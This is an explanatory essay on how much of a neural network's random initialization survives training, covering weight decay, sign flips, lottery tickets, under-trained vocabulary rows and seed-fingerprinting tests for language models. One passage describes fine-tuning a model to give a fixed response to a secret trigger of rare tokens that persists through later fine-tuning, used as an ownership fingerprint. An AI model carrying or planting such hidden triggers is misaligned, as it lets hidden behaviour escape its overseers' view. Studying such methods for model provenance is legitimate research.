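For the weights that do decay, c measures only the direct contribution of w₀. This would be enough in linear regression, where the part of the starting point that the data don't affect would shrink by the factor c and every run would approach the same solution. But in a neural network, the gradients depend on the current weights, so different starting points lead to different updates. Bergsma and colleagues acknowledge that the moving-average picture leaves this out, and use it because it helps predict experimental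 results.

A model with one weight, w, shows the problem. Its output is w², its target is 4, and it is trained by gradient descent with weight decay λ = 0.1. If w starts at 0.1, it settles at 1.987, slightly below 2 because of the decay, and if it starts at −0.1, it settles at −1.987. The coefficient c falls to zero in both runs, but the sign of the initial weight still determines the final weight, however long training continues.

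Here the two solutions compute the same function, but two solutions of a large network may not. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that extremely small perturbations early in training reliably sent otherwise identical runs toward different minima of the loss, though the effect weakened rapidly as training went on. A difference in initial weights can therefore change the updates, and through them where training ends, even if weight decay later removes the difference's direct contribution.

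Arefin and colleagues saw a different kind of delayed effect when they applied weight decay for only part of training. They used Muon, an optimizer that keeps the size of each weight matrix's update roughly constant. In a model with 1.4 billion weights, they set λ to 0.15 for the first 44% of training and then switched it off. At a learning rate of 0.01, this reduces the direct contribution of the initial weights in the hidden layers to about one hundred-millionth of its original size. When the decay ended, the model's loss was 0.26 nats per token higher than that of a model trained without decay from the same initialization. (A nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms.) By the end of training, the loss was 0.028 nats per token lower than that of the model trained without decay.

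The lasting difference was in the size of the weights. When the decay stopped, they were 12–16% as large as in the comparison run, and at the end they were still only 60–66% as large, so each update changed them by a larger proportion. In models of up to 1.4 billion weights, decay over a tenth of training lowered the final loss if it began at the start and raised it if it began 60% of the way through. Both schedules shrink the initial weights by the same factor, so c can't explain the difference in loss.

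### Testing the scale of the random draw

Testing whether a recipe makes the initialization irrelevant to performance requires varying the initialization and comparing the trained networks. Das and colleagues did this with the initialization's scale when they measured initialization memory. They drew each initial weight from a bell curve with standard deviation σ/√n, where n is the number of inputs to the unit, and tried 25 values of σ from 0.1 to 2.5.

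Their main experiment used ResNet-9, a small image classifier with 6.6 million weights, on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with ten different seeds for every combination of the 25 scales, five optimizers (SGD, SGD with momentum, Adam, AdamW and Muon) and five batch sizes from 16 to 256, for a total of 6,250 networks. Each network trained for 300 epochs, or passes through the training images, while the learning rate fell from 0.001 along a cosine curve. They measured test accuracy at the epoch with the lowest loss on separate validation images.

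With plain SGD and a batch size of 128, average test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Training accuracy was at least 99.5% at every scale, so the networks differed almost entirely in how well they handled new images. Adam, AdamW and Muon reduced the spread to 4.3, 4.7 and 4.0 percentage points.

Weight decay doesn't explain the improvement. Adam ran without it, so c, the fraction of the initial weights directly retained, was exactly 1. AdamW's λ was only 0.0001, which would leave c at about 0.995. A network's accuracy can become nearly independent of its initial scale while c stays close to 1, because the accumulated updates can outweigh the initial weights without shrinking them.

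The networks' normalization layers help explain why scale matters so much to SGD. Multiplying the weights that feed into such a layer by 25 hardly changes what the network computes, but it makes their gradients 25 times smaller. Since the weights are also 25 times larger, each SGD step changes them by a proportion 625 times smaller. Adam divides out the size of the gradient, so its proportional change is only 25 times smaller.

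In this experiment, changing the initial scale has largely the same effect as changing the learning rate. Large initial weights change little relative to their size, as in lazy training, which also gave poor test accuracy on CIFAR-10. The 26-point drop may therefore come from a less useful way of learning rather than from a poor initial function that persists in the trained network.

### Fitting the training data is not forgetting

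Training SGD for longer hardly changed the spread. When Das and colleagues extended the low-learning-rate runs to 5,000 epochs, the spread at a batch size of 16 was 21.9 points, compared with 22.8 after 300 epochs. This control used a single seed and five of the scales, but a spread this large is unlikely to be due to the seed.

SGD nearly stops when the network fits its training data, because its steps are proportional to the gradient, which becomes tiny once the loss is close to zero. Many solutions fit the data, and plain SGD with a low learning rate stays near the first one it reaches. Which one it reaches first depends on the initialization.

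Adam's rescaled steps, by contrast, can remain substantial while the gradients shrink. The validation accuracies of the networks that began at the largest scale, with a batch size of 128, show the contrast:

| Optimizer | On first reaching 99.5% training accuracy | After 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 59.5% | 61.2% |
| Adam | 79.9% | 86.3% |

Continued movement after fitting can't be the whole explanation, though, because Adam was already 20 points ahead when it first fitted the data. With batches of 64 or fewer, Adam reached its lowest validation loss before it reached 99.5% training accuracy, and the spread at that lowest loss was already small.

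SGD can also lose its dependence on scale. At a batch size of 16, raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.01 cut the spread from 22.8 points to 9.7, and a rate of 0.1 cut it to 4.5. At a batch size of 128, the spread was 23.8 points with a rate of 0.01 and 8.1 with a rate of 0.1. Adding L2 regularization, which adds a penalty on large weights to the loss and is equivalent to weight decay under plain SGD, worked much better. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.01, the spread was 0.3 points at both batch sizes.

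The well-tuned recipe that left no measurable gap used a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, a weight penalty of 0.0005 and random changes to the training images. At a batch size of 128, average test accuracy was 94.2% from both σ = 0.1 and σ = 2.5, the only two scales that Das and colleagues tried with this recipe. This result is a better guide to ordinary practice than the 26.5-point spread, which came from a low-learning-rate recipe they chose as a diagnostic.

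With SGD at a batch size of 128, the spread was smaller in deeper networks than in ResNet-9, at 24.2 points with 56 layers and 20.4 with 110. But these deeper networks failed to fit the training data when they started with large weights. The 56-layer network reached only 61% training accuracy at the largest initialization scale, so its poor test accuracy there is mainly a failure to train. The smaller spread is therefore not evidence that deeper networks forget their initialization better.

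### Three forgetting clocks

Das and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on three running totals, which they call clocks, rather than on the number of epochs:

| Mechanism | Clock |
|---|---|
| Random variation between batches in SGD | (1/B) Σηₖ² |
| Weight decay or L2 regularization | λ Σηₖ |
| Adaptive steps, as in Adam | Σηₖ |

Here B is the number of examples in a batch and the sums run over all training steps. All three can be derived from the network with two weights and the output abx, in which gradient flow never changes D = a² − b². Let x = 1, and let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to the product ab. A step of ordinary gradient descent changes a to a − ηgb and b to b − ηga. When one squares both and subtracts, the terms proportional to η cancel, which leaves

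D_new = (1 − η²g²)D

D shrinks at each step, but only in proportion to the square of the learning rate η, which is a millionth when η is 0.001. SGD estimates the gradient g from a batch of size B, and the variance of that estimate is proportional to 1/B. Near a solution the average of g approaches zero, but the estimates from single batches still vary, and this variation shrinks D by about η²/B per step. This rate sets the first timescale for forgetting the initialization. Smaller batches speed up the forgetting because they make each estimate noisier and fit more steps into an epoch.

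At each step, weight decay multiplies both a and b by 1 − ηλ, so it multiplies D by (1 − ηλ)². Over a whole run, these factors multiply to about exp(−2λΣηₖ), which is the square of the coefficient c. The second clock is therefore the exponent in c.

Adam scales the steps for a and b separately, so the terms proportional to η no longer cancel in general, and D can change by an amount proportional to η at each step. An Adam step usually moves a weight by no more than about η, so the third clock, Σηₖ, is also roughly the farthest that a weight can travel. In the main experiment at a batch size of 128, this was about 47, whereas most initial weights were well below 1.

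For low-learning-rate SGD at that batch size, the first clock reaches only about 0.0007 after 300 epochs and 0.012 after 5,000, if one ignores the cosine schedule. This fits the failure of the longer run. The L2 experiments allow a closer check, because different settings can give the same value of λΣηₖ:

| Learning rate | L2 penalty | Batch size | λ Σηₖ | Spread in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
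| 0.001 | 0.001 | 128 | 0.09 | 23.8 points |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 128 | 0.94 | 18.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 128 | 0.94 | 17.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 16 | 3.8 | 6.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 128 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 16 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 16 | 7.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 128 | 9.4 | 0.3 |

These values also ignore the cosine schedule, which would roughly halve them all. Most of the spreads come from a single seed. The two settings at 0.94 differ tenfold in both learning rate and penalty, yet their spreads are almost equal. The spreads of the two settings at 7.5 agree less well, and the setting with the higher learning rate forgets more. The clock predicts the broad pattern, but the learning rate seems to have an additional effect.

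Values on different clocks aren't comparable, because each clock leaves out unknown constants. For example, SGD without a penalty reaches about 4.7 on the first clock with a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 16. The spread is still 9.7 points there, compared with 0.9 points at 4.7 on the weight-decay clock.

A large value doesn't guarantee forgetting either. Das and colleagues ran several optimizers on the loss (ab − 1)² from a = 1 and b = 6, where D is −35. Adam with exact gradients moved D only to about −27 and then stalled. Near a solution, the gradients become much smaller than the constant Adam uses to prevent division by zero, so the steps vanish. When they used varying batches instead, the gradients from single batches never vanished and D went to about zero. Their proofs for larger linear networks show how fast quantities like D can change, but not that they always shrink.

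### Scale and seed

The experiments show that suitable training can remove the effect of the initial scale on accuracy. Das and colleagues conclude more broadly that we shouldn't expect initialization to leave "a persistent fingerprint" under modern training with plenty of regularization. Their measure can't support this, because its averages hide differences between seeds.

Networks with equal accuracy can also behave very differently. A classifier with 94.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images gets 580 of them wrong. Two such classifiers could make the same 580 mistakes, or they could share none and disagree on 1,160 images, with zero spread in accuracy either way.

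The weights may retain traces of their initialization even when its scale barely affects accuracy. Adam nearly eliminated the effect of initialization scale on accuracy without weight decay, so nothing in those runs directly shrank the initial values. Whether those values remain recognizable depends on how far the updates moved each weight. In language models, a statistical trace of the random seed can also survive in the outputs.

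## Experiments that follow marked and individual weights

The most direct way to learn how far training moves each weight is to record or mark the initial weights and check them again afterwards. Some experiments track millions of individual weights, and the simplest uses only a picture.

### A letter stamped on a weight matrix

Jesus and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of equal width, drawing the initial weights from the uniform distribution that Glorot and Bengio recommend. With 512 units in each hidden layer, the weights between the two layers form a 512 by 512 grid, which can be shown as an image with one pixel per weight. The researchers marked the letter "a" on this grid by setting every weight outside the letter to zero and leaving the weights inside it at their random values. Training could change all the weights in the grid.

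The networks trained on HASYv2, a dataset of about 150,000 images of handwritten symbols in 369 classes, using SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 128 images. After 1,000 epochs, or about 1.2 million steps, the letter was still clearly visible and showed no sign of fading. Networks reached about the same loss with or without a mark, whatever its shape.

With 256 units per layer, however, the loss fell for a while, then rose abruptly when training overshot. The letter faded gradually and changed most when training diverged. In ten runs at each width, Jesus and colleagues found that networks with more than about 300 units per layer never diverged. They describe this threshold as specific to the architecture and the data, and they found no networks that diverged on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

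They suggest that SGD can find good solutions only near its starting point, because none of their networks that moved far from it reached a low loss. That conclusion is too general to draw from one kind of network and one optimizer setting. A lower learning rate might have prevented the overshooting in the narrower networks. Language models can train well even though their weights are far from their initial values after a few thousand steps.

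The lack of weight decay matters even more. Jesus and colleagues don't mention any, and their loss function has no penalty on large weights. Their measurements also suggest there was none. When they plotted final weights against initial weights, the most common final value was almost exactly the initial value in every layer of the wide networks. Weight decay would have pulled that value toward zero. At their learning rate, even a decay of 0.0001 would have reduced the direct contribution of the initial weights to about 0.0008% over 1,000 epochs. The experiment therefore shows that SGD alone doesn't erase a mark, but not whether a mark would survive an ordinary modern training setup.

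A letter that is still visible after training is also fairly weak evidence that the weights moved little. The initial weights inside the letter have a typical size of 0.044. If training added an unrelated change of that typical size to every weight in the grid, the typical size would become 0.044 outside the letter and 0.063 inside it. The letter would still stand out, even though the weights inside it had changed by as much as their initial size.

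Some of the background weights may also have been unable to change. If all the weights feeding a unit in the second hidden layer lie outside the letter, the unit starts with an input of exactly zero. TensorFlow, which these experiments used, treats the slope of a ReLU at zero as zero, so the unit would receive no gradient and those weights would stay at zero however long training lasted.

The plot of final against initial weights is better evidence, because it shows that most weights changed very little and that those with large initial values tended to grow larger in the same direction. Jesus and colleagues explain this growth as an early advantage that builds up. Training strengthens weights that happen to be slightly more useful at the start, much as children born early in the selection year tend to do better in youth sports.

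### What it takes for a weight to change sign

If large weights mostly grow and small weights mostly stay put, few weights should cross zero. Sakai and Ichikawa came to this question from model compression. Storing a weight takes one bit for its sign and more bits for its size. Compression methods can reduce the sizes to less than one bit per weight, but they have difficulty compressing the signs.

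To see why, they examined three trained models: the language model TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat, the image classifier ResNet18, and MLP-Mixer-B16, an image classifier built from fully connected layers. They took three-by-three patches of signs from the weight matrices and counted how often each of the 512 possible patterns occurred. The patterns were almost equally common, so each sign carried nearly one bit, as a coin flip would. The singular values of the sign matrices were also close to those of random matrices of plus and minus ones.

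Random-looking signs could come from the initialization or from training on noisy data. Sakai and Ichikawa therefore trained a 12-block transformer from scratch and compared the signs of its weights with their initial signs every 50 steps. The flip ratio in this run typically stayed well below 0.5. The run used Adam on synthetic token sequences and lasted 5,000 steps, which is very short compared with language-model pretraining.

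A flip ratio well below 0.5 doesn't mean that the weights have barely moved. If the initial weights and their changes follow independent bell curves centred on zero, with standard deviations σ and s, the expected flip ratio is

(1/π) · arctan(s/σ)

| Size of the changes relative to the initial weights | Flip ratio | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
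| 10 | 0.47 | 0.10 |

Even if the changes were twice as large as the initial weights, about two thirds of the weights would keep their signs. Signs therefore tend to persist from initialization, but they are only a crude measure of how far the weights have moved.

Most weights keep their initial sign because they need many steps to reach zero. Suppose a weight starts at 0.02 and no training step moves it by more than 0.0003. It needs at least 67 steps in the same direction to reach zero. If steps of that size go up and down at random, they mostly cancel, and reaching zero typically takes about 67² steps, or roughly 4,500. Weights that start close to zero can cross it much sooner, so most sign changes happen early.

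Sakai and Ichikawa turn this into a theorem about repeated flips. They define an outer region, where a weight is at least ρ away from zero, and a narrow band within ε of zero. ε is smaller than ρ but at least as large as the biggest step, so a weight can't get from the outer region on one side of zero to the outer region on the other without entering the band. They count a flip only when a weight makes this full crossing, so a weight that jitters around zero doesn't add a flip at every step.

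Two probabilities then limit the number of flips. Let h be the probability that a weight, after first being in the outer region, enters the band before training ends. Let g be an upper limit on the probability that it enters the band again after returning to the outer region. A weight can complete k flips only if it enters the band at least k times, so

P(at least k flips) ≤ h · g^(k−1)

plus a small allowance for steps that break the size limit. If h were 0.2 and g were 0.1, at most 20% of weights would flip once or more, 2% twice or more, and 0.2% three times or more. This is a geometric tail, in which each further flip is less likely by a constant factor.

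The proof is simple because most of the work is in the assumption that g is below 1. Sakai and Ichikawa also prove a sufficient condition for SGD, but no realistic training run satisfies it. Among other things, it requires

√(2 · ΔL · Σηₜ) < ρ

where ΔL is the range of the loss and Σηₜ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. With ρ = 0.001, as in their experiments, and a loss that ranges over one unit, all the learning rates together would have to add up to less than 0.0000005. Their bound on h has a similar problem in long runs, because it allows every step to push the weight toward zero. The theorem explains what pattern to expect if returns to zero are rare, but experiments have to show that they are rare.

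The pattern appeared in a small transformer that Sakai and Ichikawa trained for 2,000 steps to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays. Most weights had few or no complete flips, and the share with at least k flips fell roughly geometrically at each of four learning rates. Larger batches made returns to zero less common, as the theory predicts, because the gradients were less noisy. A constant learning rate produced more flips than schedules that lower the rate over time.

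### From 30 million to 13 billion weights

Sakai and Ichikawa then repeated the measurement on 12 transformers with about 30 million to 12.9 billion weights. The estimated share of weights with at least one complete flip fell by almost a factor of ten from the smallest model to the largest. The estimate of g also fell and was close to zero in the largest models. They conclude that weights in large language models strongly tend to keep their signs.

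However, these models trained on very little text for their size. Each trained for 1,000 steps on one 64-character passage per step, or 64,000 characters in total. The largest model had about 200,000 weights per character of training text, whereas Llama-2-7B had almost 300 tokens of training text per weight.

The settings also made sign flips unlikely. The initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.02 and the learning rate was 0.0003. If a weight's gradients were pure noise, Adam would move it by about 0.0003 × √1000 = 0.0095 over the run, which is less than half the standard deviation. By the formula above, about 14% of signs would differ at the end even if the model had learned nothing. The models kept most of their weights in a 16-bit format too coarse to register some small updates. For a weight of 0.04, for example, the format rounds away any change smaller than about 0.00012.

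The sweep does show that, over the first 1,000 steps, flips become less common as models grow. This trend may not hold over hundreds of thousands of steps, especially since weight decay keeps pulling weights toward zero. Sakai and Ichikawa use the term "sign floating" for an extreme case, in which a very strong penalty on the size of the weights holds them near zero, where their signs can change freely.

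### Signs chosen before training

If training mostly keeps the initial signs, a developer can choose signs that are easy to store. Sakai and Ichikawa fill two matrices, G and H, each with two columns, with random numbers and give every weight the sign of the corresponding entry of GHᵀ. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, 16,384 random numbers then determine almost 17 million signs. A seed can generate those random numbers, so the signs take up almost no storage.

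To protect this template, they redraw initial weights that are too close to zero and penalize weights that come near zero later. The penalty stays constant for the first half of training and then gradually disappears. In a small character-level transformer trained for 12,000 steps, a suitable combination of the two methods reduced sign changes to about one weight in a thousand per step, but it raised perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by about one point.

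At one in a thousand per step, each weight crosses zero about 12 times on average over the whole run. This rate includes repeated crossings by the same weight, so it can't show how much of the template survived. The final sign matrices are better evidence, because they were much closer to low-rank than the signs from ordinary training.

A stricter version uses the template to fix every sign and compresses only the weights' magnitudes. On two character-prediction tasks and one text-classification task, this worked better below one bit per weight than applying the same compression to the raw weights. The method has to begin before training, so it can't convert a model that has already been trained.

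Like the stamped letter, the template is an arbitrary pattern that a network can retain while it learns something else. This suggests that many sign patterns will work, as long as training can adjust the sizes of the weights. Signs can still matter, since networks in the experiments with fixed weight sizes learned image classification entirely by flipping signs.

### Do small weights stay small?

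A weight can keep its sign and still change greatly in size. In *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models*, Schoots, Jackson and colleagues (2024) wanted to explain why wide and narrow networks could lose a similar proportion of their weights before accuracy fell by five percentage points. One possibility was that the weights that started small stayed small and unimportant. To test this, they compared the smallest 40% of the weights in each layer before training with the smallest 40% afterwards.

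They trained fully connected networks on handwritten digits with SGD, and convolutional networks (which scan an image with small filters) on CIFAR-10 with Adam. Neither used weight decay. They report these overlaps, averaged over ten initializations:

| Network and layer | Narrowest network | Widest network |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, first layer | 25.5% | 3.1% |
| Fully connected, second layer | 22.1% | 4.6% |
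| Convolutional, first layer | 59.2% | 58.9% |
| Convolutional, second layer | 58.3% | 58.8% |

Schoots and colleagues compare these values with a chance level of 16%, because two unrelated sets that each contain 40% of the weights would share 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of all weights. They tentatively conclude that initialization can't explain their result for fully connected networks but may partly explain it for convolutional ones.

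The numbers don't fit this description. As a share of all weights, the overlap can't exceed 40%, yet the convolutional values are close to 60%. As a share of the smallest 40%, the overlap could reach 100%, but chance alone would give 40%. The 3.1% for the widest fully connected network would mean that almost all the weights that started in the smallest 40% were no longer there after training. That would be surprising in wide networks trained by SGD with a learning rate of 0.001, whose weights should barely move.

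The tables make more sense if they give the share of initially small weights that did *not* stay in the smallest group. Chance would then be 60%, and the highest value in either table is 59.6%. The fully connected values would fall with width because weights move less in wider networks. If this reading is right, about 97% of the small weights in the first layer of the widest fully connected network stayed small, while those in the two convolutional layers stayed small at close to the chance rate. This would reverse both conclusions. The reading is only an inference from the pattern of the numbers, so the overlaps are poor evidence either way until someone checks it against the code that Schoots and colleagues published.

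### Lottery tickets

The lottery ticket hypothesis was once the best-known argument that particular initial weights matter. In 2019, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed that a randomly initialized network contains a small subnetwork, a "winning ticket", that can learn the task about as well as the whole network. To find one, they trained the full network, removed the smallest weights, and reset the remaining weights to their initial values. The list of weights to keep is called the mask.

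Later research went further and found that some subnetworks of a random network perform well without any training of their weights, according to *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024). The survey also reports a proof that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork about as accurate as any given target network with bounded weights. These results don't show that ordinary training works by selecting from random weights, because gradient descent changes the weights and doesn't search for a mask.

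The original procedure worked in fairly small networks but failed in deeper ones. In *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) studied a fix: resetting the remaining weights to their values from shortly after the start of training. They repeatedly trained ResNet-20, an image classifier with 272,000 weights, and removed the smallest 20% of the remaining weights each time. When they reset the weights to their values at step 500, subnetworks with 16.8% of the weights matched the full network's accuracy. Resetting them to their initial values gave worse results.

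Step 500 comes less than 1% of the way through training, but the network has changed a lot by then. In the first ten steps, the gradients are large and many weights change sign. After one epoch, or about 400 steps, the network classifies 55% of images correctly, compared with 91.5% at the end of training. A ticket taken from step 500 therefore depends on early learning as well as on the random initial weights.

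Hattie Zhou and colleagues reported in 2019 that keeping only the signs of the initial weights was enough to preserve a winning ticket in small convolutional networks. If this held in general, a network whose weights kept their signs through training would also keep the most useful part of its initialization. Frankle and colleagues tested this by combining the signs from one point in training with the sizes from another, then training the subnetwork from those combined weights.

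| Signs from | Sizes from | Result with step 500 | Result with step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later step | Later step | Full benefit | Full benefit |
| Later step | Initialization | No better than the initial weights | Partial benefit |
| Initialization | Later step | Partial benefit | Partial benefit |

At step 500, the learned signs gave no benefit without the learned sizes, even when paired with newly drawn random sizes. The learned sizes helped even with the initial signs. By step 2,000, the learned signs had become more useful, although only 9% of the signs had changed since step 500.

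This fits the finding that training leaves most signs unchanged, because the early progress lies largely in the sizes of the weights. A network can therefore keep most of its initial signs even when its performance comes mainly from training. But the experiment tested how well sparse subnetworks could learn with further training, not how a finished dense network behaves.

The arrangement of the sizes matters too. When Frankle and colleagues shuffled the step-500 weights within each layer, the subnetworks did no better than when trained from their initial weights, even though each layer contained the same values. Shuffling only among weights with the same sign helped slightly at step 500 and substantially at step 2,000. At step 500, the subnetworks also tolerated random noise up to somewhere between half and one standard deviation of the initial weights. Which weights have grown relative to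 others therefore matters more than the exact values or their overall distribution.

In *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) investigated why a mask found from one initialization works poorly with another. They suspected that the hidden units were in a different order, so they rearranged the mask to match the new network. This significantly improved accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Part of what ties a ticket to its initialization is therefore the arbitrary order of the hidden units, rather than the particular values of the initial weights.

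*Find A Winning Sign* (2025) revives the claim that a winning ticket needs only the signs of its weights. *AC/DC on a Budget* (2026) tracked signs in a method that alternates between training all the weights and training only a selected few. Most of the weights in the final network either never changed sign or made their last change by the end of the warm-up. Later sign changes happened mostly in the first few phases of full training when removed weights returned with their old values, but continued for longer when they returned at zero. This would be expected if distance from zero keeps a weight from changing sign, since a weight that restarts at zero can move in either direction.

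### Vocabulary rows that training rarely reaches

In language models, some weights stay near their initial values because training rarely updates them. Each token in the vocabulary has its own row in the input embedding table, and developers usually build the vocabulary from a separate, smaller collection of text. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) explains that some tokens may therefore occur rarely or never in the model's training data. Land and Bartolo call such tokens "under-trained" and use "untrained" only for those that clearly never occurred.

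A token's input embedding receives a gradient only when that token appears in a training batch. If the token never appears, weight decay can shrink the embedding toward zero but can't change its direction.

Many models also have a separate output table, whose rows determine the probability of each possible next token. Here even an unused token receives a gradient. If the model gives token v a probability p and the next token is something else, the gradient of v's output row is

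p · z

where z is the list of numbers that the last layer passes to the output table. Each step therefore makes the token slightly less likely. The gradients shrink as p approaches zero, so the row may move only a little, but all the unused tokens receive similar pushes and their rows drift in similar directions.

Cai, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *UTF*, used this drift to find under-trained tokens in four language models with about 7 billion weights each, including versions of Llama 2 and Gemma. Following Land and Bartolo's method, they removed a component common to the whole output table, averaged the rows of tokens known to be unused, and looked for other rows that pointed in nearly the same direction as the average. The method works because training has moved the under-trained rows together, so finding a row this way doesn't show that its initial values are intact.

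*Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026) gives a sense of how common neglected input rows are by checking 291 repositories of openly released models for rows with a length below one millionth.

| Type of model | Repositories with near-zero rows that real inputs can reach |
|---|---|
| Same table for input and output | 0 of 101 |
| Transformers with separate tables | 47 of 152 |
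| Gated and hybrid models with separate tables | 20 of 38 |

Models with a single table have no such rows, which fits the account above, since the output side gives every row a gradient. Weight decay may have caused the near-zero rows in the other models. A row of 4,096 random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.02 has a length of about 1.3, and the 500,000-step recipe discussed earlier would reduce it to about 0.0003. Reaching one millionth would take a longer run or stronger decay. Alternatively, the developers may have set some rows to zero from the start. Those rows would then preserve the initialization perfectly, but there would be no random draw to recover.

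Fine-tuned models inherit these rows from the models they started from. In gated models, which multiply signals together to control the flow of information, a near-zero row can make the gradients overflow when its token appears in the fine-tuning data. This loses the learning signal from the whole batch. Ordinary benchmarks rarely reveal the problem because they seldom contain these tokens.

Cai and colleagues used under-trained tokens to fingerprint models so that their owners could later recognize them. They fine-tuned each of their four models to respond to a secret sequence of 11 to 15 such tokens with a fixed sequence of five others. Llama-2-7B-Chat still gave the secret response after further fine-tuning on each of four other data sets, probably because those data hardly ever contained the tokens. The fingerprint came from fine-tuning and carries no information about the random initialization,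 but it shows how well rarely used parts of a model can preserve earlier changes.

In a model with separate input and output tables and no weight decay on them, the input row of a token that never occurs in the training text keeps its initial values exactly. The row is used only when its token occurs, so training never changes it, and it has no effect on text that doesn't contain the token. Some of the best-preserved weights may therefore be the least important. A visible letter or a count of unchanged signs can't show whether preserved weights matter. To find out, one has to change the weights in the trained network and see whether the outputs change.

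## Traces of the random seed in language model outputs

Before training, a language model's predictions depend only on its input, its architecture and the random seed that set its weights. If it keeps predicting the same token on random text, the cause must be the architecture or the seed.

### Predictions before training

Li and colleagues gave 2,000 sequences of random tokens to a small untrained transformer modelled on GPT-2 and recorded the highest-scoring next token for each. In a random draw of 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000, hardly any token should come up more than twice. The model's most common prediction came up 58.5 times as often as the most common token in such a draw, which corresponds to 117 times compared with 2.

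The effect was stronger in a model with 1.2 billion weights. On sequences of 1,024 tokens, a single token made up 10.2% of the predictions for one seed, and a different token made up 6.35% for another. Each seed's most predicted token was the same for sequences of 64, 256 and 1,024 tokens. Li and colleagues used the same token embeddings and output table for both seeds, so the difference came from the layers in between.

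They describe this preference for certain tokens as robust across architectures, but it nearly vanished in their small Llama-style model. There the most common token made up 6 to 9 out of 10,000 predictions, while 10,000 uniform draws from Llama 2's 32,000 tokens would produce a top count of 4 or 5. The top token also changed with the length of the input, for both seeds.

The strong preference that Tong and colleagues had earlier described in a Llama-style model looks almost the same as uniform random choice. In that model, about 20% of the tokens accounted for 80% of 10,000 predictions. In 10,000 uniform draws from 32,000 tokens, about 21% of the tokens would account for 80% of the draws, because most tokens would never come up. The striking preferences are therefore those of the GPT-2-style models.

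### How random weights single out a token

In each transformer layer, an attention block combines information from different positions in the text, and then an MLP block, a small network with one hidden layer, processes each position separately. The model scores each token by taking the inner product of z, the last layer's output at the final position, with that token's row in the output table.

In an untrained model, these rows are random and have similar lengths, so no token has a general advantage. The model can repeatedly favor one token only if z points in a similar direction for different inputs. Li and colleagues found this similarity in a 12-layer GPT-2-style model, where the cosine similarity between the z of different random inputs averaged 0.46. It was 0.25 in a model with only MLP blocks and about 0.0001 in a model with only attention blocks.

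The MLP blocks produce this common direction because their activation functions treat positive and negative numbers differently. The outputs of a ReLU are never negative, so every hidden unit has a positive average output. The next weight matrix turns these averages into a fixed list of numbers that is present whatever the input. If a unit's incoming signal follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average output of the ReLU is σ/√(2π) and its average square is σ²/2. The expected cosine similarity for two unrelated inputs is the square of the average divided by the average square:

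(σ²/2π) / (σ²/2) = 1/π ≈ 0.32

A second such layer raises the similarity to 0.49, and Li and colleagues prove that it approaches 1 as the number of layers grows. With tanh, whose outputs for x and −x differ only in sign, the similarity stays at 0. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. GELU is almost a straight line near zero, but normalization layers spread its inputs widely enough for its asymmetry to matter.

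Attention doesn't create a common direction, but it strengthens one that already exists. In an untrained model, the attention weights are nearly equal, so the block roughly averages over all T positions. Averaging preserves what the positions have in common and divides the squared length of the rest by T. After one ReLU layer, the common part makes up 1/π of the squared length, so the similarity between two sequences becomes

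(1/π) / (1/π + (1 − 1/π)/T) = T / (T + π − 1)

For 128 positions this is 0.98, the same value Li and colleagues measured in a simplified network. Real transformers add each block's output to its input instead of replacing the input, which preserves more of the differences between inputs.

Both the direction and the token whose output row lies closest to it depend on the random weights. In 76 of 100 untrained models, this token was also the most common prediction. The Llama-style model probably behaves differently because its activation function, SwiGLU, multiplies the asymmetric signal by a second random signal. The second signal is negative about as often as it is positive, so most of the common part should cancel.

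Untrained attention also treats the first position differently, because there are no earlier positions to average over. The variance of the block's output falls as 1/i at position i. Li and colleagues connect this with attention sinks, the tendency of trained language models to direct much of their attention to the first token regardless of what that token is. When they rescaled the attention output to even out the variance and trained a small Llama-style model for 200,000 steps, the model developed almost no attention sinks. Its perplexity on one standard test was 21.0, compared with 21.3 without the change.

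But the rescaling stayed in place throughout training, so this experiment can't separate the effect of the initialization from that of the changed architecture. The imbalance is also the same for every seed, so although an attention sink may well originate in the untrained network, it can't be used to identify the network's seed.

### The SeedPrints test

Training changes a model's most common predictions completely, so a comparison of favourite tokens would soon fail. SeedPrints, the test that Tong and colleagues designed, looks for a subtler resemblance between two models:

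1. Generate many random inputs. Each is a sequence of random vectors that replaces the usual token embeddings, so it can't match any text that a model has memorized.
2. Run both models on the same inputs and record their outputs. These can be the scores for all the tokens or the numbers in z, which Tong and colleagues call the hidden state.
3. Average each output dimension over the inputs. List the dimensions with the lowest averages in each model, and keep those that appear on both lists.
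4. For each of these dimensions, calculate the Kendall correlation between the two models' values across the inputs, after converting the values to relative probabilities.
5. Calculate the same correlations for two tables of independent random numbers, and test whether the models' correlations are higher. A p-value below 0.01 counts as evidence of a common origin.

Tong and colleagues chose the lowest averages because training raises the scores of tokens that occur in the data and lowers the rest, which makes low scores steadier. Li and colleagues, four of whom also worked on the first paper, say they chose the highest. But both papers report exactly the same p-values for hidden states in Llama-style models, so one description is probably wrong.

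The test examines a model's outputs but requires access to its weights, because ordinary chat interfaces accept only text and don't return hidden states.

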